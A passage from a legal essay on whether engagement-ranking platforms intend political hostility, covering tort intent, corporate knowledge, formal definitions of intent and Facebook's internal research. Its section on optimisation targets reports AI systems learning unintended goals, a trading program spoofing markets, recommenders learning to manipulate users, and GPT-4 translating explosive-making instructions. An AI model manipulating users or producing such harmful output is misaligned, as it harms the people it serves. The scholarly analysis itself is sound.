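The drafters can answer that in a negligence or recklessness case, the court decides whether the risk was justified, so the poisoner does not go free. The objection also has a problem with scale. If a rival with 100,000 users ran the same feed, with the same test results and the same attitude to them, its chance of causing at least one attack in a year would be about 1%. Only the larger firm would have "intended" violence, and only because it had more customers. That seems to me too odd to accept as an account of anyone's state of mind, though the larger firm's size is a good reason to expect more care from it.

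The limit is less convincing when the consequence is hostility itself. The drafters had in mind rare accidents in a large and useful activity, whereas the firm's test detected a shift in average hostility across a whole population. The test doesn't identify who changed, since an average shift of two points could mean that everyone moved by two or that one user in ten moved by twenty. Even so, the firm knows that it is making its users as a group colder towards their opponents, whereas a knife manufacturer knows only that some customers will cut themselves. The canvasser gains little from this, because courts don't award damages for dislike and the firm never measured violence.

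### How a company comes to have a state of mind

A company can only know or want things through its people. Under the ordinary American rule, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, and if the tort requires intent, the employee's intent is enough. Agency law also treats a company as knowing most of what an employee knows that matters to their job. These rules are easy to apply in the invented case, because the head of product both read the results and made the decision.

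A researcher might know about the test and the security staff might know that hostile users had attacked people, while the engineer who set the weights knew neither. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine such separate knowledge. The bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid knowledge by dividing up their work.

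Other courts have refused to apply this "collective knowledge" doctrine when a statute requires a guilty state of mind. In *Southland Securities v. Inspire* (2004), a securities fraud case, the Fifth Circuit looked for that state of mind in the individual officials responsible for the statements at issue. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected collective knowledge in a case about false claims for government money, partly because it would let a claimant establish guilt by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

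The collective knowledge doctrine fits the invented case badly. The bank's employees held facts that, once combined, triggered a duty to file a form. In the invented case, predicting an attack requires an inference from the researcher's findings and the security reports, and if nobody drew that inference, nobody was certain an attack would happen. Purpose is even harder to establish by combining what different employees knew. Collective knowledge is more useful for showing that a company had enough information to take precautions, which is a question of negligence.

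English criminal law traditionally required the guilty mind of someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". Since 2023 the acts of senior managers have also been enough for economic crimes. These rules favour large organisations, where the people at the top are less likely to know the details.

### Helping someone else do harm

Because an attacker's intent is easy to prove, claimants often argue that a platform helped the attacker. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their services, did too little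 to remove it and recommended its content to users.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It used the common law on aiding and abetting to read the statute as requiring conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the platforms to a telephone company whose customers arrange drug deals by phone. He found that the families were complaining more of a failure to stop ISIS than of active misconduct, according to the public radio station WUSF (2023). The families had not connected the companies' help closely enough to the nightclub attack, and under their theory the companies would have aided every ISIS attack anywhere.

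The recommendation algorithms did not change this. According to the opinion, as quoted in Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, they "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching any content with any user who is likely to view it. The publication expected companies to use the passage in other suits, including those over teenagers' mental health.

A claimant in a polarisation case can distinguish *Taamneh* in two ways. Thomas introduced the remark with "As presented here", so it describes the families' allegations and is not a finding about how the algorithms work. The families also had no evidence like the invented firm's test. The people who keep a formula can know that it favours one kind of content even if the formula takes no account of content. But aiding and abetting requires an underlying wrong, and disliking the other party is lawful. The canvasser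 would have to show that the firm consciously took part in the assault, and a thermometer reading is no evidence of that.

The Court has since applied similar reasoning to American gun manufacturers, which Mexico accused of helping dealers who supplied drug cartels. The Court unanimously rejected the suit in 2025. Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) quotes the Court's view that a merchant is not generally liable for misuse even when it knows that "in some fraction of cases misuse will occur". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to control.

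In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), music companies sued an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were copying music illegally. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports the holding that "mere knowledge" of infringement does not establish intent. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), plaintiffs can now establish intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Two justices thought the majority had restricted secondary liability unnecessarily but agreed that the evidence did not prove intent, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

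*Cox* is a copyright decision and does not bind courts in tort cases. It is still a problem for claimants, because the claim there failed even though the provider knew which accounts were at fault. Knowledge that would count as intent if the defendant did the harm directly may not be enough if the defendant only supplied a service. Claimants therefore have good reason to argue that the ranking is the company's own act.

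### Which claims need which state of mind

The table shows what the main claims require and how far the invented firm's test would help to prove it.

| Claim | State of mind | What it must concern | Does the test help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Purpose or substantial certainty | Harmful or offensive contact | Hardly: it measured attitudes |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Purpose, substantial certainty or recklessness | Severe distress | Only if it also measured distress |
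| Aiding and abetting | Conscious participation | Another person's wrong | Hardly |
| Punitive damages | Often conscious disregard | Others' rights or safety | Yes, if senior managers knew of a danger |
| Deception statutes | Often none | A misleading statement or omission | Yes, if the firm denied the effect |
| Negligence | None | Unreasonable risk | Yes, on foreseeability |

Cooley Law School's teaching materials note that a claimant must prove the other elements of an intentional tort as well as intent, such as the contact in battery. The ALI Adviser's *Torts* lists a separate tort of "purposeful infliction of bodily harm", for which, as the name suggests, substantial certainty is not enough. Bublick adds that courts may impose further requirements when the harm is emotional or economic. For emotional distress, American courts require extreme and outrageous conduct, and a company would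 defend the ranking of lawful posts as ordinary business.

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the claimant, can be awarded for a less blameworthy state of mind than intent, but often only if someone senior held it. In California, conscious disregard for other people's safety can qualify as "malice" if the conduct was also despicable. The claimant must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one. Against a company, the claimant must also show that an officer, director or managing agent acted with that state of mind, or authorised or approved the conduct. A junior researcher's knowledge would not be enough. Claimants must win the underlying claim first, so punitive damages are unavailable if the case fails on causation.

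Deception statutes concern what the firm told its users rather than what it did to them. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Commission must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but it need not prove intent to deceive. State laws vary. New York's general statute requires no intent, while Illinois requires that the company intended consumers to rely on the deception. Neither state requires that the company wanted anyone to become hostile. If the firm had told users that its feed did not increase hostility, after the head of product had read that it did, the test would be direct evidence that the statement was false. A slogan about bringing people together would probably be too vague to count as deceptive.

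## Whether an optimisation target can itself show intent

A company that ranks content by engagement must specify in numbers what its system should maximise. People rarely record their motives this way, so a claimant might hope to prove the company's purpose from the formula, without emails or testimony. Some legal scholars think a written objective makes intent easier to prove. Others think machine learning makes intent nearly impossible to prove, or that liability should no longer depend on it.

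### What a written objective reveals

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination can be easier to detect when a firm hires by algorithm. A manager who turns down a woman may lie about the reason or not know it. To train hiring software, however, a firm must specify which outcome the software should predict, such as sales or attendance. People choose that outcome, the inputs and the past data, and a training program turns those choices almost mechanically into the program that scores applicants. Investigators can examine the choices, and can rerun the training with a different outcome to count how many women the firm would have hired.

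Even on this account, the objective alone does not prove intent. A firm might select for attendance because it values attendance, or because it expects that choice to exclude women with children. Kleinberg and colleagues look for the "smoking gun" in an explanation that clashes with the firm's history, as when a firm says attendance matters most but has ignored it for years in its reviews and promotions. Similarly, a platform might say it weighted comments heavily to encourage good conversation, but have only ever judged the feed by time spent.

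The method works only if firms keep their training data and other records. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that unless the law requires this, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also confine their argument to decisions that pick people from a pool. This limit matters for polarisation because a feed's effect on hostility occurs in its readers, whereas the harm in hiring is visible in the software's output, a list of who got the job. An expert who reruns a ranker on stored data can count the partisan attacks each user would have seen, but needs an experiment on real people to learn how the attacks affected them.

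### What a learned strategy hides

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, imagines a share-trading program built from neural networks. Its designer gives it market data, a Twitter account and one instruction, to maximise profit. It learns to repost news articles around the time of its trades, and to place orders and rapidly cancel them. One share price crashes, the program profits, and investors sue for market manipulation. The designer can truthfully answer that nobody told the program to do these things and nobody can explain why they work. Bathaee concludes that if liability depends on whether the designer intended the effect, it will almost never be found.

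In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld a trader's conviction for spoofing, the practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". If a program learned to spoof on its own, there would be no such instruction to cite as evidence of intent.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite Bathaee as an example of the fear that anything could happen inside the black box. They reject that fear because the data and the objective largely determine the result. For a feed, each side is partly right. The company chooses the weights, so it can't claim to be surprised by the formula, but it may not know in advance which posts the formula will favour or how those posts will affect readers.

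Bathaee's argument depends on that surprise, which fades as the owner sees what the system does. The trading program did its damage within months, whereas a ranking system runs for years while its owner measures the results. Bathaee accepts that a trader may be wilfully blind if they see a program constantly placing and cancelling orders and do not intervene.

Bathaee would replace the ordinary intent test with a sliding scale. The less anyone understands a system, and the less anyone supervises it, the less proof of intent a claimant should need. If a system is both opaque and unsupervised, liability would depend only on whether it was reasonable to use it at all, so negligence largely replaces intent.

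### Doing without intention

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would stop looking for the system's intention. AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so making liability depend on intention might immunise whoever uses them. Ayres and Balkin instead propose rules for how companies design, train and deploy AI, so that the companies bear the cost of the risks they create. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) likewise focuses on whether each person or company involved behaved responsibly, given what it knew of the system's tendencies.

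Judging a company by whether it took an unreasonable risk, rather than by what its program intended, suits a harm that nobody at the company noticed. It works less well if someone did notice, because employees have intentions in the ordinary sense. The test would be the same for a firm that set out to inflame its users before an election and a firm that never checked its feed's effects, although the first behaved much worse. The law can still consider the owner's intent even if it disregards the program's.

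Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the problem rests on a mistake about what legal intent is. They see intent as a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, which has never simply described someone's mental state. In their view, this is why courts infer it from conduct, impute it from one person to another and sometimes treat it as a fiction. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates whether an AI system is a legal person from whose intent the law should find in its conduct, and argues that the second question doesn't depend on the first.

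Juries routinely infer purpose from behaviour, but a court would still need to know which behaviour of a ranking system justifies an inference about the company's purpose. Formal definitions of intention might help because they give an expert witness something to test.

### Two formal definitions

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, bases a definition of direct intent on criminal law. Under this definition, an agent, human or not, directly intends a result if it had other actions available, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. An agent can aim at a result implicitly, by not choosing alternatives that it foresaw were less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends including implicit aims as a description of how courts reason about someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires.

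The clause is too broad because it counts a foreseeable side effect as intended whenever the agent could have avoided it. Someone who has a tooth pulled could have avoided the pain by staying at home, so under this clause the patient aims at the pain, which Ashton elsewhere treats as a side effect. Similarly, a feed that could foresee hostility would intend it every time it showed a post attacking someone when it could have shown a recipe.

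Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a narrower definition based on the agent's reasons. Suppose an agent takes action *a*, which causes outcome *o*. The agent intended *o* if some other action, *a′*, would have been just as good for the agent had *a′* also been guaranteed to cause *o*.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

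The full version allows for chance and for several reasons at once. It compares the agent's policy, π, which is its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy, π̂:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with the outcomes Y held as π would have made them

Utility is whatever the agent maximises, and Y is a set of outcomes in particular circumstances. If the inequality holds, and removing any outcome or circumstance from Y would make it fail, the agent intended everything in Y. The definition uses a set because one reason may not be enough to make an agent act. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and who would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Removing the mailing list from Y makes no difference to the inequality, so joining it was not one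 of her reasons.

Under this definition, an agent that intends an end also intends the steps it takes to achieve it. A robot sent to make coffee, for example, intends to get the beans. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility.

### The test applied to a feed

Applied to hostility, the test is whether a feed that showed a partisan attack would still have scored the attack higher than the alternatives if the reader had been certain to become more hostile whatever the feed showed. If so, hostility was a side effect; otherwise, it was a means to engagement.

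The answer depends on how far ahead the system looks. In a variant of the click model described earlier, let *h*, between 0 and 1, be a reader's hostility to the other party. The reader clicks on a neutral article half the time and on an attack with probability ½ + ½*h*. Seeing an attack raises *h* by 0.2 for the next day. The system shows one article a day and maximises expected clicks over either one day or two. Over two days, it always shows an attack on the second day, so only the first choice varies.

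| Case | Attack first | Neutral article first | Neutral article first, hostility rises anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, *h* = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two days, *h* = 0 | 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 |
| Two days, *h* = 0.2 | 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 | 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 | 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20 |

A system that optimises for a single day's engagement gains nothing from making the reader more hostile tomorrow. It would select the attack even if the reader were going to become more hostile anyway, so the hostility is a side effect.

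When a system optimises for engagement over two days and the reader starts out neutral, an attack article gets no more engagement on the first day than a neutral one. Its only advantage is that it leaves the reader more hostile for the second day. If the reader were certain to become that hostile anyway, the neutral article would do just as well, so the hostility is a means to engagement.

In the last row, the simple question gives a misleading answer. The attack still leads by 0.10 when hostility rises anyway, which suggests that the hostility is a side effect. But the gap is also 0.10 when the extra first-day clicks are guaranteed without the hostility, and it closes only when both are guaranteed. Under the full definition, the system intends both, like the woman with several reasons for giving to charity.

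X's published formula counts only immediate reactions, so it resembles the one-day system. Lasting hostility is therefore a side effect of that formula, however much the feed produces. In a system that maximises return visits over several months, hostility could be a means of increasing those visits. A claimant should find out early the period over which the system maximises engagement.

The table depends on how readers respond as well as on the period, and no objective contains information about their responses. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender that maximises watch time for a user who likes either comedy or drama but will also watch anything addictive. Matching the user's taste and showing addictive content both earn the maximum score, so the written target is equally consistent with serving the user and with exploiting a weakness.

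Ward and colleagues also propose testing a system from the outside, by guaranteeing an outcome whatever the system does and checking whether its behaviour changes. When they tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence alerted it to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An expert who tests a feed on users who are already hostile has the same problem. The feed no longer needs to make those users hostile, but their hostility also changes what they click on.

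### Anger, and the problem of closeness

The distinction between means and side effects comes from the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good enough end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The standard illustration compares a bomber pilot who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who destroys an arms factory, knowing that the same number of civilians will die next door.

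The table concerned hostility that lasts until the next day. The anger a reader feels on seeing a post is a better candidate for a means, because it comes before the comment and helps to produce it. The partisan attack scored 0.49 when a comment counted as 15 likes. Suppose that a sober report about the same party would normally draw likes from 4% of readers and comments from 1%, for a score of 0.19. If readers were already angry, and the comment rate rose to 3% as a result, the report would score 0.49 too, so the anger was a means to the attack's higher score.

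Compared with a recipe, the same anger looks like a side effect, because angry partisans would still have little to say about the recipe. The definition requires only one suitable alternative, but the investigator decides which alternatives to consider. An expert who leaves out the sober report will reach the opposite conclusion from one who includes it.

The company can reply that it wanted comments and did not care whether they were angry or cheerful. This reply raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a pilot who bombs civilians to break morale needs them only to seem dead until the war is over, so he could call their actual deaths a side effect. If that excuse works, almost any harm can be redescribed as a side effect. In an example discussed by Philippa Foot, cavers trapped behind a man stuck in the only exit blow him up with dynamite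 and say that they meant only to clear the way. Most people find this absurd because the explosion and the death are too close to separate, but there is no agreed way to measure closeness.

Warren Quinn argued that a plan can use its victims even if harming them serves no purpose, as long as it deliberately involves them in something harmful and works because they are involved. By that standard, a feed that gets comments by provoking its readers is using them, even if its owner says cheerful comments would have served just as well.

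These arguments help claimants with momentary anger, because being furious at a political party is hardly separate from being hostile to it at that moment. They help much less with the lasting coldness that a feeling thermometer measures, since users comment whether or not the feeling persists. Momentary anger is easier to describe as intended, but it is too brief to be the injury in most lawsuits.

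Courts can avoid much of this where substantial certainty counts as intent, because that standard covers side effects too. Ashton's definition of this kind of intent, called oblique intent, also covers side effects that are certain only if the plan succeeds. A man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane for the insurance money can't be sure that anyone will die, but he is sure that people will die if his plan succeeds, and for Ashton that is enough. In the same way, a company may doubt that a new ranking will increase engagement but be certain that any increase will come with more hostility, and its doubt would be no defence. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a companion paper, formalises the idea in a way that does not require knowing what the actor values, which helps if a company keeps its objective secret.

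### From the system's intention to the company's

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system can intend an outcome that its designers did not. They apply the definition to an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right-hand end. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, but it had learned a different goal, so anyone who inferred their purpose from its behaviour would have been wrong.

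Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that recommenders could learn to manipulate people in the same unplanned way. They characterise manipulation by whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it pursues that incentive systematically or by chance, whether people are unaware of its influence, and whether the influence harms them. They call systematic pursuit of the incentive "intent", but stress that this usage does not relieve designers of responsibility.

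Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that angry posts spread partly because rankers learned to recognise and promote them, although the behaviour of users and authors could explain the same pattern. They cite as some evidence that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait. Such a correction also suggests that whoever ordered it knew the system tended to promote these posts. A company that later removes the correction to win back engagement can hardly say that the result surprised it.

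Ashton suggests that a system's intent could be useful evidence of its owner's intent, though it would not settle the question. How useful it is depends on what the owner knew. The evidence is strong if the company asked for the behaviour, as Coscia did, or chose a long-term objective after its staff had explained what that objective would reward. It is weaker if the company learned of the behaviour later and kept the system. If nobody at the company looked at how the system behaved, the system's intent is almost no evidence of the company's.

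An engineer's intent may also not show in the optimisation target. An engineer might raise the weight on comments because furious posts attract them, which makes hostility part of the plan. The ranker still has no term for hostility and treats every post alike, which has led some courts to call such systems neutral.

Ward and colleagues' question therefore has to be asked about the company as well as the system. The invented firm's engagement feed widened the gap between the parties by two points and kept people online 5% longer. For the company, the question is whether the head of product would still have preferred that feed if the other one had widened the gap by the same two points. If the head of product believed that people stayed longer because they had become more hostile, the other feed would have seemed just as good, and hostility was the means of keeping them online. If the head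 of product believed that people stayed because the engagement feed was better at finding posts about their hobbies, that feed would still have seemed better, and hostility was a side effect.

The firm could check which belief is true by removing only the hostile political posts and seeing whether the extra 5% disappears. If it does, the firm will have shown that hostile posts hold attention, which is not quite the same as showing that lasting hostility does. A test that an expert runs after the lawsuit begins would also come too late to show intent, because intent depends on what the firm's decision-makers believed when they chose the formula.

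## How a company's state of mind is proved

Executives seldom record an intent to harm people, so a jury usually has to infer a company's state of mind from what its staff measured, warned about and decided. Claimants get most of this evidence through discovery, and journalists get some of it through leaks. American courts treat what employees say about their own work as statements by their employer, so a jury can read a memo whose author never testifies. Showing how far the memo circulated is often harder, but it matters because a warning that stayed within one team proves much less than the same warning emailed to the chief executive.

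### What each kind of document can prove

Most of the evidence in these cases is better at proving knowledge than purpose.

| Evidence | That the company knew of a harm | That it wanted the harm | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Strong, if decision-makers read it | Weak | One employee's opinion |
| Product experiment | Very strong, for whatever it measured | Weak | Wrong outcome, or too short |
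| Rejected fix | Strong | Weak, unless staff valued the harm | Other reasons to reject it |
| Launch decision | Depends on what the memo discusses | Strong, if it lists the harm as a benefit | The stated aim was benign |
| Targets and bonuses | Weak | Weak | Every business has targets |
| Public denial | Moderate | Weak | An opinion or a slogan |

Vivid remarks by employees don't always prove much. In the states' lawsuit against Meta over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes one employee who wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to promote engagement, and another who called Instagram "a drug". Remarks like these show what one person believed, and a company of Meta's size can usually find somebody who believed the opposite. They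 count for more when the writer is reporting a measurement, or when a senior person replies.

The same order cites an email in which Meta's chief financial officer asked for updates on goals for teenagers, including one for millions of teen users. Such targets, and any bonuses tied to them, prove that a company wanted engagement, which nobody disputes. A claimant can use them to show motive, because a manager whose bonus depends on comments has a personal reason to reject a change that would reduce commenting.

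A public denial must be compared with what the speaker knew at the time. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Facebook researcher had blamed the company's recommendation tools for the growth of extremist groups, and Facebook replied that it had fixed the problem. According to a later Journal report excerpted on Election Law Blog, an internal presentation that August still found hyperpartisan groups using Facebook's tools to grow. The presentation is evidence that the reply was wrong, but not that whoever gave it earlier in the year knew it was. If the company had repeated the claim in September, the presentation would be much better evidence that it knew the claim was false.

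Internal research can also help a defendant. In a 2021 contribution to The Wall Street Journal, Meta defended its studies as a way to understand how its services affect people so that it could improve them. The law gives that argument some weight, because a company that finds a danger and acts on it has a good defence against a charge of conscious disregard. Most cases that go badly for defendants are ones in which the company did not act on its research.

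### What an A/B test tells the company that ran it

Technology companies routinely try out changes to a feed with an A/B test. They pick users at random, give one group the new version, leave the others on the old one and compare what the two groups do. Because chance decides who gets which feed, the groups have on average the same politics, habits and friends, and they live through the same news. The group without the ranker therefore shows what would have happened to the other group without it:

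effect of the ranker ≈ average outcome with the ranker − average outcome without it

A/B tests undermine a common defence. In 2021 a Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Wall Street Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That could help explain why users in 2021 differ from users in 2011, but not why two groups in an A/B test differ, because both groups have lived through the same decades. Any difference between them comes from the feed or from chance.

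The company can also work out how likely chance is. Suppose that the invented firm with 100 million users surveyed 10,000 people on each feed, and that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other has a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

40 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.57 points

The firm found a difference of two points, about 3.5 standard errors. If the feeds had the same effect, a difference that large would turn up less than once in two thousand times. The true effect plausibly lies between about 0.9 and 3.1 points, so the firm can be confident that the effect is real but less sure of its size.

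Few defendants have knowledge this direct. A chemical company may have only animal studies and comparisons between exposed and unexposed workers, who differ in other ways. The invented firm had a randomised trial on its own customers, and the head of product had the result when making the decision. The trial also showed that the firm would lose 5% of users' time if it chose the other feed.

A company learns from an A/B test only what the test measures. If it records only clicks and viewing time, it does not learn whether its ranking increases hostility. The test also misses most of the effect on people who write posts. Political parties write for the feed that most users see, so a small comparison group with the ranking switched off still reads posts written to suit that ranking. If the ranking makes politicians nastier, both groups see the nastier posts, and the difference between the groups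 will understate the harm.

### Facebook's research on division, 2016 to 2020

The fullest public record of a company studying this subject comes from Facebook, now Meta. The record is historical, as Meta has changed its ranking several times since.

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, and wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of that activity came from two features that suggested groups to users.

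The 64% figure probably counts joins that came through a recommendation, and some of those users would have found the group by searching or through a friend. It therefore probably doesn't prove that Facebook caused most of those people to join, though it is often read that way. To learn how many joins the recommendations caused, Facebook would have had to switch them off for a random set of users. The presentation is still good evidence of knowledge, because it reported that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" and the company had the means to check.

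A slide in a 2018 presentation to senior executives read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness," and warned that "if left unchecked" they would feed users more and more divisive content to gain attention and time. The first quotation is the most useful sentence in the record for a claimant because it describes divisive content as the way the system gets its engagement. But it describes how the algorithm works rather than what anyone intended, and its author wanted the company to stop. To prove purpose, a claimant would need to show that an executive read the slide and kept the system because it exploited users' attraction to divisiveness.

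Facebook had a task force, Common Ground, working on polarisation in 2017 and 2018. According to its documents, the problem was the vilification of opponents, which is close to what researchers call affective polarisation, and the team did not try to change anyone's opinions. It proposed features to increase "empathy, understanding, and humanization of the 'other side'". Its ideas included moving an argument about vaccines in a parenting group into a temporary subgroup and recommending a wider range of groups. The team warned that its proposals might reduce engagement and called some of them "antigrowth".

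The second batch of internal documents was copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, who released them in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses them to trace what the company learned about the 2018 weights, which favoured comments and reshares. The documents show that Facebook adopted these weights for commercial reasons as well as for users' well-being, because comments, likes and reshares had been falling and it feared that people would eventually leave.

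Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone expected angrier politics at the launch. James Barnes, a former employee, told the Journal that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. The warnings came afterwards:

- In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a top official to complain that the most divisive posts were going viral. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race.
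- In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had moved from half negative posts to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm.
- Parties in Spain told the researchers that "harsh attacks on their opponents" drew the most engagement.
- Data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and one of them called it "an increasing liability".

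Facebook's state of mind changed over time. In January 2018 there was at most a risk that it could have investigated. By the spring of 2019 its researchers had reports of the same pattern from several countries. These reports came from people with an interest in the ranking, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. The reports are evidence that Facebook had notice of the pattern, but they are weaker than a measurement of it.

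The data scientists' phrase "side effects" helps the defence a little, because a jury might take it to mean that even the critics inside the company thought hostility was an unwanted result, though the data scientists were not using the term as philosophers do.

### Why Facebook refused the fixes

Some proposals failed for reasons that had little to do with revenue. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people who heard him. He and others also worried that some changes would hurt conservative publishers more, while Republicans were accusing the company of bias. Facebook's staff had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced conservative content more.

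Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the news feed's Integrity Team, proposed a change called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of posts favoured by the most active accounts. Those accounts were much more partisan than average, and Facebook's engagement measures gave a user who interacted with 1,500 posts far more influence than one who interacted with 15. Kaplan objected that the change could hurt publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who approved the change with its weighting cut by 80% and, according to people briefed on the meeting, asked staff not to bring him anything like it again.

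The clearest case of Facebook refusing a change to protect engagement came in 2020. The 2018 system boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share as they passed down a chain of reshares. Staff called this boost "downstream MSI", after the phrase "meaningful social interactions". In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the issue, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing this, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

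Claimants value the memo because it records a tested change, its known benefit and a condition for refusing it in one document about the chief executive. A jury could infer from it that he understood the ranking was spreading harmful material and would accept that rather than lose much engagement. But the memo also weakens any claim of purpose, because someone who would remove a harm if he could do so without reducing engagement does not want the harm for its own sake. Whether he regarded the harm as a means to engagement depends on why he thought the reshared posts drew comments, which the memo does not record.

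The tests behind the memo tracked false content and engagement, not how users felt about the opposing political party. In a polarisation case, a claimant could use them to prove that Facebook knew the boost spread false stories, but would need other evidence that it knew users were becoming more hostile.

### Meta's answer and its changes since

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity, answered the Journal's 2020 report in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He accused the newspaper of using "a couple of isolated initiatives" to suggest that the company did not care. He listed limits on which groups Facebook recommended, more than 60 fact-checking partners and steps against clickbait, and said some measures came "at the expense of revenues". He also defended the internal vetting process, nicknamed "eat your veggies", as a way to anticipate unintended uses of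 new products.

Rosen's list also included the 2018 change to the News Feed, which he presented as part of an effort to reduce divisive news. By then, Facebook's data scientists had been writing for at least a year that the change rewarded anger. A claimant could show the jury both the list and the warnings, but would still have to prove that Rosen had read the warnings, and he would answer that he was describing the aim of the change.

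In 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, complained in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) that the newspaper had attributed "egregiously false motives" to the company's leaders. He called the allegation that Facebook ignored its own research "just plain false". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy management, told the Associated Press that "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021). The Stepanov memo makes her statement hard to defend, though Facebook could say that it had already made the safety change where it mattered most, on civic and health posts and in a few countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia.

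Haugen treated such contradictions as a legal wrong in themselves. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that she told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, that Facebook had made "material misrepresentations and omissions" on subjects that included its role in political division. A commentary published by Thomson Reuters was sceptical, because conduct that damages society is not enough for a securities case, which needs a misstatement of fact or an omission that makes another statement misleading.

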